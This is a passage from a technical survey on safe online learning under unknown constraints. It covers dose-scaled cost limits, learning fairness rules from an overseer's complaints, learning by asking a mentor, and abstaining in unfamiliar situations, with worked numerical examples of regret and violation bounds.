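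$$C_t=g(\alpha_t)\,\big(\langle X_t,\mu^*\rangle+\xi_t\big),$$

where $X_t$ is the context, $\mu^*$ is unknown and $\xi_t$ is sub-Gaussian noise with constant $R$. The known function $g$ rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at full dose. It multiplies the noise as well as the mean, so larger doses have less predictable effects. The requirement is $\Pr(C_t\le\tau)\ge1-\delta$ for a threshold $\tau>0$, and it holds if

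$$g(\alpha_t)\Big(\langle X_t,\mu^*\rangle+R\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\Big)\le\tau .$$

Suppose the mean cost at full dose and the threshold are both 0.5, and $R=0.5$. A limit on the mean allows the full dose, but with $\delta=0.05$ the condition above allows only $g(\alpha)=0.29$. If the noise is normal, the cost then exceeds the threshold about 0.7 percent of the time. This is well under 5 percent because the condition has to work for every sub-Gaussian distribution.

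The learner needs no separate safe starting action because a zero dose has exactly zero cost. To learn $\mu^*$, it divides each observed cost by $g(\alpha_t)$, which leaves the mean plus noise of constant size. A tiny dose is therefore as informative as a large one, whereas in the earlier problems small actions gave weak signals. This depends on the assumption that all the noise shrinks with the dose. If a sensor adds an error of 0.05 at every dose, dividing by $g(\alpha)=0.01$ turns it into an error of 5, ten times the assumed $R$.

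The algorithm plays the most promising dose in a pessimistic set. Its regret is $\tilde O(d\sqrt T)$, with a factor that grows like $1/\tau$ when the threshold $\tau$ is small. The tolerance $\delta$ does not appear in the bound because the benchmark must satisfy the same condition, so the drop from a full dose to 0.29 in the example does not count as regret.

In synthetic tests, the algorithm exceeded the threshold in 0.02 percent of rounds. A baseline that limits only the mean did so in 23.9 percent of rounds at the lowest threshold and 13.2 percent at the highest. The baseline met its own requirement, so these figures show how much the two requirements differ. Another test used battery data, with current as the dose and temperature as the cost. To obtain a true $\mu^*$, the researchers fitted a linear model to part of the data and treated it as the truth, so the test does not show what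 happens when the linear model is wrong.

The tolerance $\delta$ applies to each round, and a separate $\delta'$ covers errors in estimating $\mu^*$. Keeping the chance of any violation among 1,000 patients below 5 percent, not counting estimation errors, would require $\delta=0.00005$, which lowers the permitted $g(\alpha)$ in the example from 0.29 to 0.18.

### When the unlikely event happens

The high-probability theorems bound the probability that a run violates the constraint, but not the size of the violation. If the confidence set does not contain the true parameter, the constraint value can be as high as the set of allowed actions permits. The learner may also exceed the limit many times in a row, since it keeps choosing actions near the same wrong boundary. The version of OSOCO that satisfies the constraint in expectation is an exception, because its choice of $\delta$ accounts for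 the largest possible violation.

Lowering $\delta$ has little downside when the model is right, but it hardly helps when the model is wrong. In the example with 1,000 readings at ±0.2, lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to one in a million widens the noise part of the confidence radius by 54 percent. With the wrong model, the largest certified action falls only from 1.75 to 1.70, where the true constraint value is still 2.30. A fixed cap on the action would help more. If the learner could never play above 1.2, the constraint value could not exceed 1.32, whatever model it used.

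## Unknown social rules as the constraint, 2018–2026

People often have to follow rules that nobody has written down. A new employee must work out which decisions need a manager's approval, and a software agent with access to someone's email must work out which messages it may send without asking. Both could be treated as learners whose unknown constraint is the rule. The readings would be other people's complaints or approval, and the safe starting action would be to do nothing or to follow custom.

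The closest match in the literature comes from research on fairness. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, consider decisions such as lending. In each round the learner sees $k$ applicants, each described by $d$ numbers, and picks one at random with probabilities $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$. The expected reward is an unknown linear function of the chosen applicant's description. The rule is that similar applicants must have similar chances:

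$$|\pi_i-\pi_j|\le\|Ax_i-Ax_j\|,$$

where the unknown matrix $A$ determines which differences between applicants matter. After each round an overseer names every pair for which the learner broke the rule, but not by how much. Gillen and colleagues have in mind a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but cannot define it.

### Learning from complaints

The learner keeps an estimate of the distance $\|Ax_i-Ax_j\|$ for each pair of applicants. It plays the probabilities that look most rewarding among those the estimates allow. If the overseer names a pair, the estimate for that pair was too high. If the learner used the full difference allowed for a pair and the overseer does not name it, the estimate was not too high. Otherwise the learner leaves the estimate unchanged.

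Suppose the same two applicants return in every round, with known expected rewards of 1 and 0.4, and the true distance between them is 0.3. If their chances differ by $g$, the expected reward is $0.7+0.3g$, so the best choice is the largest $g$ the rule allows. The learner tries 0.5 and gets a complaint, tries 0.25 and gets none, then gets complaints at 0.375 and 0.3125. Each round halves the range of possible distances, so the learner exceeds the limit by more than 0.01 in at most six rounds. When the applicants change, the learner has to estimate the $d^2$ entries of $A^\top A$, and Gillen and colleagues use an existing algorithm that extends this kind of search to many dimensions.

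Its regret against the best fair policy is of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms and a term that grows only logarithmically with $T$. The $\sqrt T$ comes from having to learn the rewards. When the learner knows them, the regret is logarithmic in $T$. The learner breaks the rule by more than $\epsilon$ in at most about

$$k^2d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$$

rounds, however long the run. With five applicants per round, ten features and $\epsilon=0.01$, this is about 17,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Gillen and colleagues do not promise zero violations. An adversary chooses the applicants, and they say that no algorithm can then be expected to avoid arbitrarily small ones.

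Their rule applies only to applicants in the same round. If it also applied between rounds, no learner could keep both its regret and its number of violations sublinear. But many social rules work by precedent, as when an employee expects the same favour a colleague received last month.

*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) drops the assumption that the distance has a particular form. An auditor again points out violations without stating a distance measure, and both the regret and the number of violations grow more slowly than $T$.

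### Why complaints alone cannot keep a learner safe

These methods learn the rule from their own violations of it. A learner that must respect the rule in every round can safely start by giving all applicants the same chance, but the overseer never complains about equal chances, whatever the true distance is, so the learner gains no information about that distance.

In the example with two applicants, suppose the learner knows only that the distance is positive. The distance could be arbitrarily small, so a learner with $\delta=0.05$ must stay at equal chances with probability at least 0.95 as long as it receives no complaint. If the distance is 0.3, it also receives no complaint at equal chances, so with probability at least 0.95 it never leaves them and loses 0.09 per round, or 90,000 over a million rounds.

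Noisy value feedback avoids this problem because readings at safe actions depend on how far away the limit is. The social equivalent is disapproval that grows before anyone has broken a rule. An overseer who sometimes complains without cause can therefore be more useful than an accurate one. For example, the theory of Sridharan and Yoo allows feedback in which the chance of a complaint follows a logistic curve that passes through 50 percent at the limit. At equal chances, this overseer would complain in 43 percent of rounds if the limit were 0.3 away and in nearly 50 percent if it were very close, and a few hundred rounds would usually be enough to tell these cases apart. Few real overseers complain that often about fair treatment, and learning would be slower if false complaints were rarer.

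The learner can also do without complaints if its rewards carry information about the rule. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) requires that the learner never favour a worse applicant over a better one, where "better" means a higher expected reward. The learner can choose between two applicants at random until their rewards show who is better. Joseph and colleagues prove that learning under this requirement is closely tied to "Knows What It Knows" learning, in which a learner must either predict accurately or admit that it does not know. For some classes of functions, the fairness requirement makes the worst-case regret exponentially larger. Their approach also requires the rule and the learner's goal to measure the same thing, whereas Gillen and colleagues wanted to allow rules that conflict with the reward.

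### Feedback that names a rule

Sridharan and Yoo briefly consider a learner that faces $m$ rules at once and hears only the name of one of them. If rule $i$ has constraint value $g_i$, with positive values meaning a breach, the probability of hearing its name is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{g_i}}{e^{g_1}+\dots+e^{g_m}} .$$

If the three rules have values of 0.5, −0.5 and −1, the learner receives feedback on the first, which is broken, 63 percent of the time and on the other two 23 and 14 percent of the time. Sridharan and Yoo say that logistic regression on this feedback is enough for a regret bound, but they do not state a theorem.

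The feedback, as described, seems too weak for that, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the constraint values. Two rules with values 0.4 and −0.4, the first of them broken, produce the same feedback as two rules with values −0.1 and −0.9, both respected. In both cases the feedback names the first rule 69 percent of the time. With a single rule, the feedback names that rule in every round, so the learner learns nothing from it.

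The problem goes away if the observer may also say nothing, which adds a weight of 1 to the denominator. Then $g_i$ is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the learner hears about rule $i$ to how often it hears nothing. In the example, the observer would stay silent 32 percent of the time when the learner breaks a rule and 43 percent of the time when it respects both.

### Where the analogy breaks down

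People do not always object when someone breaks a rule. If they object to half of all breaches, independently each time, a breach would be followed by five silent rounds in a row only 3 percent of the time, so a few silent rounds are good evidence that the learner's behavior is acceptable. If they object to one breach in a hundred, the learner needs about 300 silent rounds for similar evidence, and it may be doing something unacceptable in each of them. If they never object, perhaps because they depend on the learner for their jobs, silence provides no evidence however long it lasts. Gillen and colleagues leave open what happens when the overseer identifies only some of the violations, or when the complaints are not consistent with any distance.

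Rules also differ between groups. A learner that can identify the group can treat it as a context and learn a separate limit for each one. When several groups are present, the learner has to respect every group's limit and identify which group a complaint came from. If one group expects a gesture that another finds offensive, no action satisfies both, so the safe set is empty and none of the guarantees apply.

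Another difficulty is that Sridharan and Yoo require starting actions that are safe in every context and under every constraint function the learner considers possible, and few acts are acceptable in every social setting. Custom may show that an act is acceptable, but not how far it is from the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues estimate this slack by repeating the starting action, but this requires measurements of its constraint value. If a customary act never draws a reaction, repeating it does not reveal the slack.

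Doing nothing may not be safe, because some rules require people to act, for example to answer a question or warn of a danger. A duty to do at least $c$ is the constraint $-x\le-c$, which $x=0$ violates whenever $c$ is positive. Stopping partway may also be unsafe, since a software agent that stops halfway through moving someone's files may do more harm than one that finishes.

Many social choices, such as whether to send an email, are also all-or-nothing. The learner cannot scale them down, as OSOCO can by playing 40 percent of a target.

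### Asking for help

A learner that can ask someone what to do doesn't have to rely on complaints. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models a learner that sees a situation described by $n$ numbers and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the learner's. The learner never observes the probabilities, so it makes no difference whether anyone objects to a breach.

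Plaut and colleagues prove that asking the mentor only occasionally is not enough in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor is safe but the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the learner in the others.

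Suppose there are 10,000 sections and two possible actions, and the wrong action adds at most 0.00005 to the risk of catastrophe in a round, or 0.000025 on average. A learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it will be wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Although each mistake adds little risk, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about $e^{-11.25}$, or one in 77,000.

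Learning becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning. The algorithm weights the candidate policies by how well they match the mentor's answers so far. It asks the mentor at random in a small share of rounds, and also whenever the mentor has not taken the proposed action in a similar enough situation. The regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors.

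The regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question both go to zero as the number of rounds grows, but very slowly when situations have many features. With one feature and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is about 0.01 and the learner asks in 10 percent of rounds. With ten features, the regret is about 0.5 and the learner asks in 72 percent of rounds.

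The proof also assumes that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. This suits rules that vary gradually across situations, such as how formally to address people of different ages, but not rules with sharp boundaries, such as a list of people who may see a document. Plaut and colleagues show that if every departure from the mentor's choice is catastrophic, a simple class of policies is not enough to make the problem solvable. The learner is also limited by what its mentor knows, which may include the customs of one group and not another.

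### Abstaining

A learner with nobody to ask may still be able to abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learner that already has a policy that works in familiar situations. In each round it either follows this policy, for a reward that is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative, or abstains, for a reward of 0. It learns nothing when it abstains. Liaw and Plaut point out that methods with zero violations generally need a fallback action with known slack. They instead assume that the reward changes gradually, at a known rate $L$, as situations become less familiar.

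They prove that a learner that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, can have infinite expected regret if extreme situations are common enough. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if every situation is very unfamiliar, because the learner, like a newcomer to a society where nothing resembles home, cannot safely find out whether acting is worthwhile.

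Their algorithm abstains in any situation more than about $\ln T$ away from the most familiar one. Within that distance, it groups similar situations together and acts in each group until the data show that acting does harm. A learner with a pessimistic set instead holds back until the data show that an action is safe. Over a million rounds with $L=1$, the learner can lose about 14 units from a single action near the edge of the trusted region, although it can gain at most 1 in a round. Liaw and Plaut regard such losses as bad but not catastrophic, though their algorithm would not be good enough for a social rule that the learner must never break.

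Regret is sublinear when situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but the bound is useful only for long runs. With one feature, the bound is of order $T^{2/3}(\ln T)^2$, plus a term for very unfamiliar situations. Always abstaining has regret of at most $T$, and ignoring constants, the bound falls below $T$ only after about 25 million rounds.

Two of the papers, one by Liaw and Plaut and the other by Plaut and colleagues, are concerned with AI systems in high-stakes settings. Neither tests its guarantee on a language-model agent, and neither do Gillen and colleagues or Sridharan and Yoo, though Liaw and Plaut include numerical simulations. A test on such an agent would need many complete runs and a record of the breaches that nobody complained about.
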